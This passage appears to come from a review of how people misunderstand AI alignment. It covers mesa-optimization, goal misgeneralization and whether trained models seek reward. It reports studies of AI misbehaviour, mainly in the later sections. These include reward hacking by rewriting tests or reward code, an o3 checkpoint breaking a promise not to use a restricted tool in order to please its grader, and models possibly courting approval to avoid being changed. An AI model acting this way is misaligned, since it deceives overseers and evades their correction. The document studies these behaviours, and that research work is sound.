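Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned these objections into a questionnaire. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies from transcripts of 42 of the interviews, then rewrote the top nine as statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey measured how common the objections were among a new group of people, but it couldn't show whether those people would have thought of them unprompted.

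He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The results for five of the statements, with average ratings for three occupations, were:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
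| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that we can always turn AIs off, but they were only a little below neutral on whether future AIs will be tools without goals. If specialists are that unsure about the second statement, a teacher can't fairly mark it right or wrong. The researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 (2.57 is 18/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), so there were probably only seven of them.

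Field concludes that experts fall into two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will lack goals, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to try to preserve themselves and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The beliefs within each group are correlated, but his diagram of them includes any correlation of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The groups also overlap. Since 77% of the experts thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

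He also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. According to his abstract, 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

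People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others). About two dozen respondents knew the term, so the 29% is about seven people. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. People can also have the idea without knowing the term, as half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most of them didn't know what instrumental convergence was.

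### Short readings, and opposite "misconceptions"

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read, then asked for the same nine ratings again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. Another was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as the comparison because it didn't mention existential risk.

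Readers found Russell the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly toward greater concern, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. The result supports that only weakly, because just 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, and a modest effect can easily fail to show up in groups that small. The passages also took less than five minutes to read and were chosen to compare arguments for concern. A text written to correct one particular belief might have a larger effect.

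The experts contradicted one another when asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said it was the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. Another thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. A third answered "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", which is almost word for word a statement that 35% of the sample had agreed with. Others named the idea that the danger comes from rogue AI, because they thought it comes from slow harm to society or from unethical corporations.

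A list of alignment misconceptions compiled by asking experts would include beliefs that other experts consider true. An expert's nomination is a good reason to investigate a belief, but it doesn't prove that the belief is a misconception.

### What surveys of AI myths count as wrong

Studies of myths about AI in general have larger samples than studies of beliefs about alignment, but they offer little evidence about alignment itself. Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 25 studies of learners, from primary school pupils to teachers. They grouped the 110 ideas they extracted into eight themes, which include treating AI as human-like, believing it is fully autonomous, and having vague fears or hopes about it. None of the themes is about whether a trained system pursues what its designers intended. The researchers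 searched the literature in December 2022, so the review also misses almost everything learners have since picked up from chatbots.

They say that not all of these ideas are wrong, and some contradict each other. Their list includes both the belief that AI works like the human brain and the belief that it is nothing like the human brain.

A survey has to be stricter, because each statement needs a correct answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Myths*, Tunga, Geriş and Çelik (2025) gave 288 Turkish university students 18 statements and scored agreement with any of them as belief in a myth. The most widely accepted was "AI is new", with which 52% agreed. For "AI is dangerous", 35% agreed, 24% disagreed and 41% were unsure. The researchers call this statement a myth because they associate it with the idea of AI inevitably turning evil or becoming conscious and taking over. But a student may agree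 because criminals use AI for fraud. Most of the experts who answered Field's questions might also be scored as believing this myth, since 77% of them thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The statement "AI can learn on its own" is similarly ambiguous. It is true in the sense that nobody sets the parameters by hand, but people still choose the data and the algorithm. Roughly a third of the students agreed with the statement, and nobody knows how they interpreted it.

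About a third of the students in the survey had taken some course or training on AI, and they believed about as many myths as the rest. They said "I don't know" less often, about 4 times in 18 compared with 5 for the others. On average, they gave about 0.6 more right answers and 0.3 more wrong ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The courses may have made students more confident without making them much more accurate. But Tunga and colleagues didn't assign anyone to training or test anyone beforehand, and several of the "right" answers are debatable.

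Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of whether people change their minds. In *Almighty ChatGPT?*, Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked gifted German pupils in grades 6 to 8 whether generative AI knows everything. The share who believed it does fell from 20% in 2023 to 16% in 2024. This drop came from differences between the cohorts, as pupils surveyed in both years showed no change on average.

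An average change of zero can hide changes in individual pupils' views. If 20 pupils in 100 hold a belief, and over the year 8 of them give it up while 8 others adopt it, the total is still 20. Jaggy and colleagues found that pupils differed significantly in how their views developed. Those with higher intelligence scores, and those who enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to revise their views. The study didn't test teaching, and the belief that AI knows everything is a misconception about capability rather than alignment. But the study does show that a year of rapid progress in AI, with chatbots widely available, didn't correct this belief by itself, even among unusually able children.

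### Building a concept inventory

Most of these surveys ask whether people agree with a statement, which reveals little about how they reason. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test designed to reveal more. Its wrong answers, called distractors, are based on real learners' mistakes. Physics teachers have long used the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 questions with five answers each, as *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) describes. The distractor a student picks shows the teacher which mistaken idea about forces to work on.

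The construction takes several steps:

1. **Choose the concepts.** Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*, looked for key ideas about AI and common misconceptions in published research, in consultations with experts, and in data they collected.
2. **Interview learners without showing them any answers.** *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) reports 26 one-hour interviews in which students thought aloud about open-ended problems. The researchers looked for patterns in the incorrect reasoning and used them to write distractors.
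3. **Write the questions**, each with one correct answer, and have experts review them.
4. **Listen to people take the test.** This shows whether they understand the questions and pick the right answer for the right reason. The cybersecurity team learned less from this step than they had hoped, because most students had difficulty explaining their choices.
5. **Try it on a large group.** Zhang, Perry and Lee (2024), in *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory*, tested their 20 questions, the AI-CI, on 981 students. They also used it with 108 middle school students who took a course on AI.

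Neither of the two AI inventories is designed to test alignment. The AI-CI covers general ideas about AI, logic systems, general ideas about machine learning, and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Mannila and colleagues describe their inventory, which came out of a 2025 working group, as a first draft for people with no training in AI. In *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bahr, a member of the group, lists some of the most persistent misunderstandings he and his colleagues have documented: that more data is always better, that AI generalises like humans, that programmers know exactly how AI reaches its conclusions, that strong AI already exists, and that AI's decisions are objective. None of these concerns the goals a trained system will pursue. School workshops have a similar focus. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career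 Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) measured changes in students' agreement with statements about topics such as training, bias and privacy.

Some of Bahr's corrections would make poor test answers. Bahr writes that every AI in use today is "narrow", specialised for one task such as generating text, and calls current chatbots "stochastic parrots with good marketing". Both claims are disputed at best. Gates could already point to Gato in 2022, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Generating text is also an odd example of a narrow task, since it includes translating, summarising legal documents and writing working programs. Teachers who treated such claims as settled would mark well-informed students wrong, and they would have to recheck their answer key every year.

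### A sample question about alignment

An alignment question should avoid these problems by asking what follows from a described situation, without asking whether AI "has goals" or "is aligned". Here is one, which nobody has yet tried on students:

> Engineers train a delivery robot in fifty warehouses, rewarding it each time it brings a parcel to the loading bay. In all fifty, a green lamp hangs over the loading bay. The robot becomes very good at the job. In a new warehouse, the green lamp hangs over the canteen. Which conclusion follows from this information?
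>
> **A.** The robot will take parcels to the loading bay, because that is what the engineers were trying to teach it.
>
> **B.** The robot won't take parcels to the canteen, because a machine has no desires and can't pursue something nobody asked for.
>
> **C.** The robot may take parcels to the canteen, but a more capable robot with the same training would work out what the engineers wanted and use the loading bay.
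>
> **D.** The robot may take parcels to either place, because heading for the bay and heading for the lamp earned the same reward in training.
>
> **E.** I don't know.

The correct answer is D. The other answers suggest different things to a teacher:

| Answer | Idea it suggests | Evidence that people think this way |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training has a purpose and passes it on to the system | Indirect: some researchers told Gates that designers would avoid the problem by choosing the right reward |
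| B | A system without desires can't pursue an unintended goal | The politics students in the account by dvd |
| C | Greater capability brings alignment | The same students' response to the paperclip story |
| E | No settled view | None needed |

The first row has the weakest evidence. dvd, Gates and Field all asked about AI systems, and none asked directly whether people think the training process itself is trying to achieve something. That misconception is well documented in biology, but for machine learning it is still mostly inferred.

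Option E is for students who don't know, like Ana in the maze example. Someone like Carla, who would bet on the loading bay, can still choose D, because the question is only about what follows from the information given.

One flaw is that a student can choose only one answer but may believe A, B and C. Her choice would then show only which idea came to mind first, and after a lesson corrected that idea, she might choose another of the three. Asking students to mark each statement as justified or unjustified would fix this. Another flaw is that a student may choose an answer for a reason that only an interview would reveal. Someone who has worked in a warehouse might choose A because she assumes that engineers would program in the location of the bay. That is a sensible assumption about robots, not evidence of a misconception about training.

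## Reading purpose into training: mesa-optimization and reward

Someone who gives answer A to the question about the delivery robot thinks that the engineers' purpose carries over to the robot. The mistake is easy to make because the engineers do have a purpose when they choose the data and the reward, which is to get a robot that delivers parcels. But the training algorithm only computes and applies changes to the parameters, and the finished robot does whatever its parameters make it do.

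People who mix these up may think that training intends to build an optimizer inside the model, that the model exists to lower its loss, or that it must want its reward. They may also think that any model with a wrong goal has an optimizer inside it.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a model's parameters. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective.

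A chess program that compares possible moves before it plays is an optimizer. Training is also an optimizer, and if it produces a network that works like the chess program, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. The criterion the network uses to compare its options is the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective training happened to arrive at that produced good scores on the training data, and programmers don't write it.

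Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what it was optimized to do, from its "goal", which is what it optimizes for, if anything. In this sense, every trained model has a purpose, but a typical image classifier has no goal.

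### How training could produce a search without planning one

"The base optimizer creates a mesa-optimizer" sounds as if the base optimizer decides to make one. Hubinger and colleagues warned against this reading, explaining that they mostly thought of the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, "not as an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent". In causal terms, some small changes to the parameters make the network compare a few more options before it acts. If those changes improve the training score, the algorithm makes more changes like them.

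They also give a toy model of when this would happen. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the model must handle N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can put its bits into ready-made rules, which have to be shared out among the N kinds. Or it can put f(x) of them into a search procedure that supplies x bits afresh in every situation. Each situation then gets

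(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search worth 10 bits in each kind of situation uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone give each one 100 bits, while rules plus search give 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds, rules alone give each one only 10 bits, while rules plus search give 8 + 10 = 18. Search is therefore more useful when situations are varied. A game like tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

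The formula could mislead a student because it assumes that training finds the best value of x, as if the algorithm had checked every possibility, which gradient descent can't do. Hubinger and colleagues add that a mesa-optimizer has to be reachable, meaning that a path of mostly steady improvement must lead to it. Half a search procedure may be useless, in which case training may never produce the other half, however useful the whole would be. This is the same problem as the valley in the earlier example, and it gives students good evidence that training doesn't foresee anything.

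### What the loss explains

"The model exists in order to lower its loss" can be true as a statement about why engineers built the model. It can also be a loose way of saying that the parameters have their present values because earlier changes lowered the loss on earlier data. It is false if it means that a lower loss in the future explains the parameters, or that the model is now working to lower its loss.

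A teacher can separate these readings by asking what a finished model would do differently if someone deleted the loss function. It would do nothing differently. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, once training is over, the model's output no longer depends on the base objective. (If the developers planned to train it further, they would need a loss function for that, but the model's next answer would still be the same.)

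A harder question is whether the model would resist being retrained with a different loss. Having been trained on the old loss gives it no reason to resist. A capable mesa-optimizer might resist, but it would be protecting its mesa-objective, which could be quite different from the loss. A student who thinks the model is loyal to its loss will get the reason wrong even if she correctly predicts resistance.

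People who know all this may still make the mistake, since even physical scientists accept more unwarranted "in order to" explanations when hurried.

### What a reward does to a policy

The word "reward" suggests something pleasant that the recipient would like more of. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a common way of training an agent by trial and error, the reward is a number in a multiplication:

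change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes the action just taken more likely. The programmer picks the step size.

Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and a separate score for each. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

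Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. If the policy takes action A, the gradient is 1 minus the probability of A for A's score, which is 0.5, and minus the probability of B for B's score, which is −0.5. With a step size of 1, the result depends on the reward as follows:

| Reward for taking A | New score of A | New score of B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
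| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The reward scales the change to the policy's two scores. After that, the policy chooses its next action using only those scores. A reward of 2 with a step size of 1 leaves the same policy as a reward of 1 with a step size of 2, so nobody could work out the reward by inspecting the policy.

This shows that a system can learn from reward without representing or wanting it, but it doesn't show that no trained system wants reward. A large language model, unlike a pair of scores, has enough capacity to represent the idea of reward, and it has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives any reward. Knowing that a particular model was trained with rewards therefore isn't enough to determine whether it seeks them.

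Most practical methods replace the raw reward with the difference between the outcome and a forecast. One part of the system, called the actor, chooses actions, and another, called the critic, makes the forecast. A reward of 1 then changes nothing if the critic had forecast 1.

### Why the CoinRun agent went right

The best-known example of a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward is the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right even after the coin had been moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which lay next to a wall at the end of every training level. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

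In these levels, a run that reached the coin also reached the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The reward therefore didn't steer the updates towards one over the other.

After the coin was moved, the agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned something else. Its forecasts were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One training process with one reward had therefore given two parts of the same system different targets, neither of which was the coin. This is hard to explain if a trained system takes on the purpose of its training.

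Since the rewards were equal, something else must explain why the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the real objective or that give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent's tendency to step right could be the sum of two weights, one that always applies and one that applies only when a coin is in view to the right. If a level takes 20 steps and the coin is in view for the last 5, a successful run strengthens the first weight at 20 steps and the second at only 5, so the agent mostly learns to go right. Real networks are far more complicated, and nobody has shown that this happened in CoinRun, but it is the right type of explanation because it doesn't require the algorithm or the agent to want anything.

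The problem is easy to miss because the agent's test score can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels where the coin was placed randomly. A player that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the paper's baseline for these accidental pickups was 55.5%. The small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

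Langosco and colleagues found that the agent learned much better when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. In those levels, getting the coin and going right earned different rewards, so the updates began to favour getting the coin.

They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training doesn't show whether the intended goal was colour or shape. Only the people who set the task can settle that, and they might not have thought about it.

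### Wrong goals without an inner optimizer

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun experiment doesn't show that the agent contained a mesa-optimizer whose objective was to go right. An agent would behave in much the same way if its network linked what was on the screen to a button, such as "jump" for lava ahead and "right" for everything else, without comparing plans.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem by a model's behaviour. On their definition, it occurs if a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The model doesn't need an internal representation of that goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

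One of their examples involves no reward. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated an expression like "j + o − 6" after asking the user for the two unknown values. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but it would be odd to infer that Gopher was searching through plans for ways to ask questions.

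Whether such cases count as failures of inner alignment depends on who is speaking, because the term has acquired several meanings since 2019. Take two agents that head for red things in the maze where the doors are now blue. One searches for routes to red things. The other follows simple learned rules that lead it to them. Both earned full reward in training. Three meanings in use give these verdicts:

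| What counts as an inner failure | Agent that searches | Agent that follows rules |
|---|---|---|
| The mesa-objective differs from the base objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | No, because it has no mesa-objective |
| The model skilfully pursues the wrong objective in a new situation | Yes | Yes |
| Training stopped before it had removed a mesa-objective that was costing the model reward | No | No |

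Someone who uses the last meaning would blame the training mazes, which contained no blue doors. Anyone who calls CoinRun an inner failure is using the second meaning, as introductions to alignment often do.

The LessWrong post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that the strict 2019 definition excludes humans, who are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, because most of our optimizing is implicit. Hubinger and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether a system needs to search to have a coherent objective.

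A student who denies that CoinRun was an inner alignment failure may therefore have read the 2019 paper carefully. Under that paper's definition, it is a mistake to infer an internal optimizer from an agent's behaviour alone.

### The dispute over reward as a target

The longest argument about purpose in training is over whether trained agents come to seek reward. Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that they generally won't. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, given the choice, reliably takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His essay covers policy-gradient methods but not agents built to plan for the highest predicted reward, which aim at reward by design.

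Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the processing that leads up to each button press, and that processing is about trash. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its parameters, it has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to do so.

An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for binning trash, selecting for reward selects equally for binning trash. The same reasoning explains CoinRun.

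Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fits Turner's view well. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points. It could observe its past rewards, so it was evidently not choosing its actions to increase its reward.

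Some critics thought Turner was right but had little to correct. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, wrote that the basic point was already in that paper. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought Turner had put it far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than he believed. Turner's essay had already offered some evidence that people made the mistake. He wrote that he had made it himself despite a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, and he quoted an introductory textbook that describes learning "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

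Neither side counted how many experts held the belief, and the quotation doesn't settle the question. A textbook sentence about maximizing reward is correct if it describes what the algorithm does to the policy. The claim that the policy itself tries to maximize reward goes further. Ngo suggests asking separately what the algorithm optimizes and what the policy optimizes, which would be a good habit for teachers too.

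The more serious criticism came from Paul Christiano, who argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever will be rewarded tends to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so he would expect gradient descent to favour it. Suppose the automatic tests that grade a coding model are wrong about 2 tasks in 100. A model that solves every task properly receives 98 rewards, while one that produces whatever the tests accept receives 100, so the updates can favour the second. In CoinRun, a difference in only 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent learned. That difference favoured the intended goal, but a difference caused by grader errors would favour following the grader.

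Steve Byrnes, who also works on alignment, replied that the order of events could matter, because an agent may come to value completing the task before it understands how its rewards work. If it later avoids actions that would bring reward without completing the task, training cannot strengthen those actions. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is less plausible when small differences between reward and task occur constantly, as they do when people rate a model's answers.

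So the dispute is largely about how often training rewards something other than doing the task, and how accurately the model represents its grader by the time that happens. Both probably vary from one system to another.

Turner later accepted a gap in his argument, which assumed that an agent starts with no concept of reward and develops other values first. A language model has the concept before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

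Turner also objects when people cite "reward hacking" as proof that models want reward, because the term covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to get a good score, such as writing the expected test results into a program. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as by altering the code that computes it. Turner says nearly all observed cases are of the first type. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward altering its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, another LessWrong post, defines reward hacking relative to the reward function that trained the model, so a model's behaviour alone is not enough to diagnose it.

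A 2026 proposal tries to combine what is right in both views by distinguishing target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from a success metric, which determines the target states it acquires. For a person, eating ice cream might be a target state, while the value conveyed by the brain's reward signal is the success metric. The proposal accepts Turner's claim that agents don't typically pursue reward as such. But under the proposal, an agent still optimizes for reward, at least if it keeps learning as it acts and has to weigh what it knows to be rewarding against the chance of discovering something better.

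This vocabulary is useful for people and animals, and for AI systems that never stop learning. It fits a model with fixed parameters less well, because nothing measures its success any more. It could also bring back the misreading it is meant to correct. In the example with actions A and B, only the algorithm used the reward, but a student who hears that "the agent optimizes its success metric" may think "the agent" means the policy.

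### Reward-seeking in language models

Experiments can now test whether some language models seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any internal concept of it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

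Normally nobody can see the difference, because a model that follows its grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the two agree. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They wrote a large set of fake documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treat a certain claim as true.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents that said the reverse.
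3. They gave both copies a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish without it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The tested models were saved at different points while OpenAI was training o3. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, but 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

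In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they all discuss honesty. Without the comparison between two copies, a before-and-after test would have made this look like an effect of the grader. The researchers also set the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law on harmless matters of coding style. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, though more on some tests than others. Its preferences changed comparatively little when they set the other authorities against one another, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

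These are strong results about the versions tested, which had been trained for capability but not for safety. They may not carry over to finished products. They show that reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning, as Christiano's argument would predict, and they fit Turner's revised view that language models are more prone to it than the agents he had in mind in 2022. They don't show that the models value reward above everything else. In the promise task, following the grader meant finishing the job, so the models didn't face the choice between reward and the task that Turner's definition describes.

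A single transcript comes closer to that. A user asked a late version of the model for an odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and it answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that reward hacking and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without taking a grader into account, while a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. Still, the two seem to be connected. In one coding test, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open-weight model and 86 for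 a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

The study's measure doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may have another goal and seek approval to keep developers from changing it. Reading the model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning contained so many layers of what "they" would want it to think that it could be interpreted in almost any way.

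*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training leaves this open. It treats training as a process that gives more influence to whatever internal patterns lead to well-rewarded behaviour. An AI can do very well under this process if it seeks reward, if it plays along to gain influence later for some goal of its own, or if it has a jumble of habits that each work in certain settings. If the reward is flawed, the motives the developers intended will do slightly worse than these, but they may survive anyway because training is never perfect. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out the important influence of what an AI might come to want after reflecting on its own motives.

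### When purpose language is harmless

Experts often use purpose language about training. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly say that the base optimizer isn't an intelligent agent, but they also describe it as a process "with the goal of creating a model". Such language is harmless if the speaker could replace it with a causal description and still make the same predictions. For example, "gradient descent tries to lower the loss" can be short for "each step changes the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss a little". Both versions predict that the loss will usually fall.

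The shorthand becomes risky when people use it to predict a model's behavior in situations that training didn't cover. "The model learned to please its raters" may mean only that training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers raters liked. Read that way, the phrase is very little help in predicting what the model will do when nobody is rating it. A listener who takes it literally will expect the model to look for new ways to please people, or to stop making an effort once the raters are gone. Either prediction could be true, but showing that would take evidence like Højmark and colleagues'.

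Some statements about purpose are literal. "This version of o3 acts on what it thinks the grader wants" is a claim about a particular model, and an experiment supports it. A student taught that all such statements are errors could easily form the opposite misconception, that a trained system can't pursue anything.

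## Thinking that a system without desires cannot pursue goals

The politics students had a good argument for thinking that AI can't go rogue: a system that does nothing until prompted, and feels nothing, has no motive to scheme and nothing to protect. The part about prompts is broadly true of today's models. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that models produce no behaviour at all until something queries them. But the argument treats three questions as one:

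- Does the system have feelings?
- Does it start acting without a prompt?
- Is its behaviour organised around an outcome?

A satnav presumably feels nothing, and it does nothing until the driver enters an address. It then directs the driver towards that address, working out another route if the driver misses a turn or a road is closed. A clock radio, by contrast, comes on by itself every morning without pursuing anything.

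The need for a prompt is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a prompt only determines when the work begins. In tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, many agents were still working days after receiving their task. People can ask whether a system's behaviour is organised around an outcome without first finding out whether it has feelings, which is much harder.

### Predicting a system by its goals

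The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached goals by asking how we predict behavior. Someone could try to predict a chess computer's next move in three ways. She could trace the electricity through its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or work from the program's design, which he called the design stance. She could also take the intentional stance and work out what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Against a good program, the intentional stance is usually the only practical one.

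Dennett, in *True Believers*, compares two views of what it means to have a belief. On the first, having a belief is an objective fact about a person's insides, like having a virus. On the second, it depends partly on who is judging, like having style or talent. Dennett wanted to keep something of both, arguing that the patterns in a system's behavior are real but that an observer can see them only by treating the system as something with beliefs and aims.

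In Dennett's example, a man phones home to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and his wife asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears the call can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle, but had no idea of beliefs or wants, would find that prediction's success miraculous, since the car might take any of many routes. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations".

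This suggests testing for goal-directedness by varying the obstacles and seeing whether the outcome stays the same. A marble rolling towards a drain stops at a pebble, but a person walking to the drain steps over it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter standard: a goal is worth ascribing if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal finds food in many ways and in response to different signals, and "it wants food" covers them all. "The thermostat wants the room to be warm" adds very little, because one switch explains everything the thermostat does.

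In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

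The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. So the agent could use a key as a means to an end, but keys also distracted it, which a yes-or-no answer to whether it "has a goal" would not show.

Behaviour can also be misleading, because an agent may fail for lack of ability, and one with bad aims may behave well because that is useful to it. Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model, and recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several steps long. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures what a model can do and then how fully it uses that ability. One test compared how many measurements a model took when its whole task was to find a block's height with how many it took when that was only the first step of a larger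 task. None of the models, which are now old, was fully goal-directed on every task.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If there is cheese and the mouse heads for it, it may be after that piece, any piece, or anything edible. More tests can rule out some of these goals, but finer distinctions will always remain. The paper concludes that a score for goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

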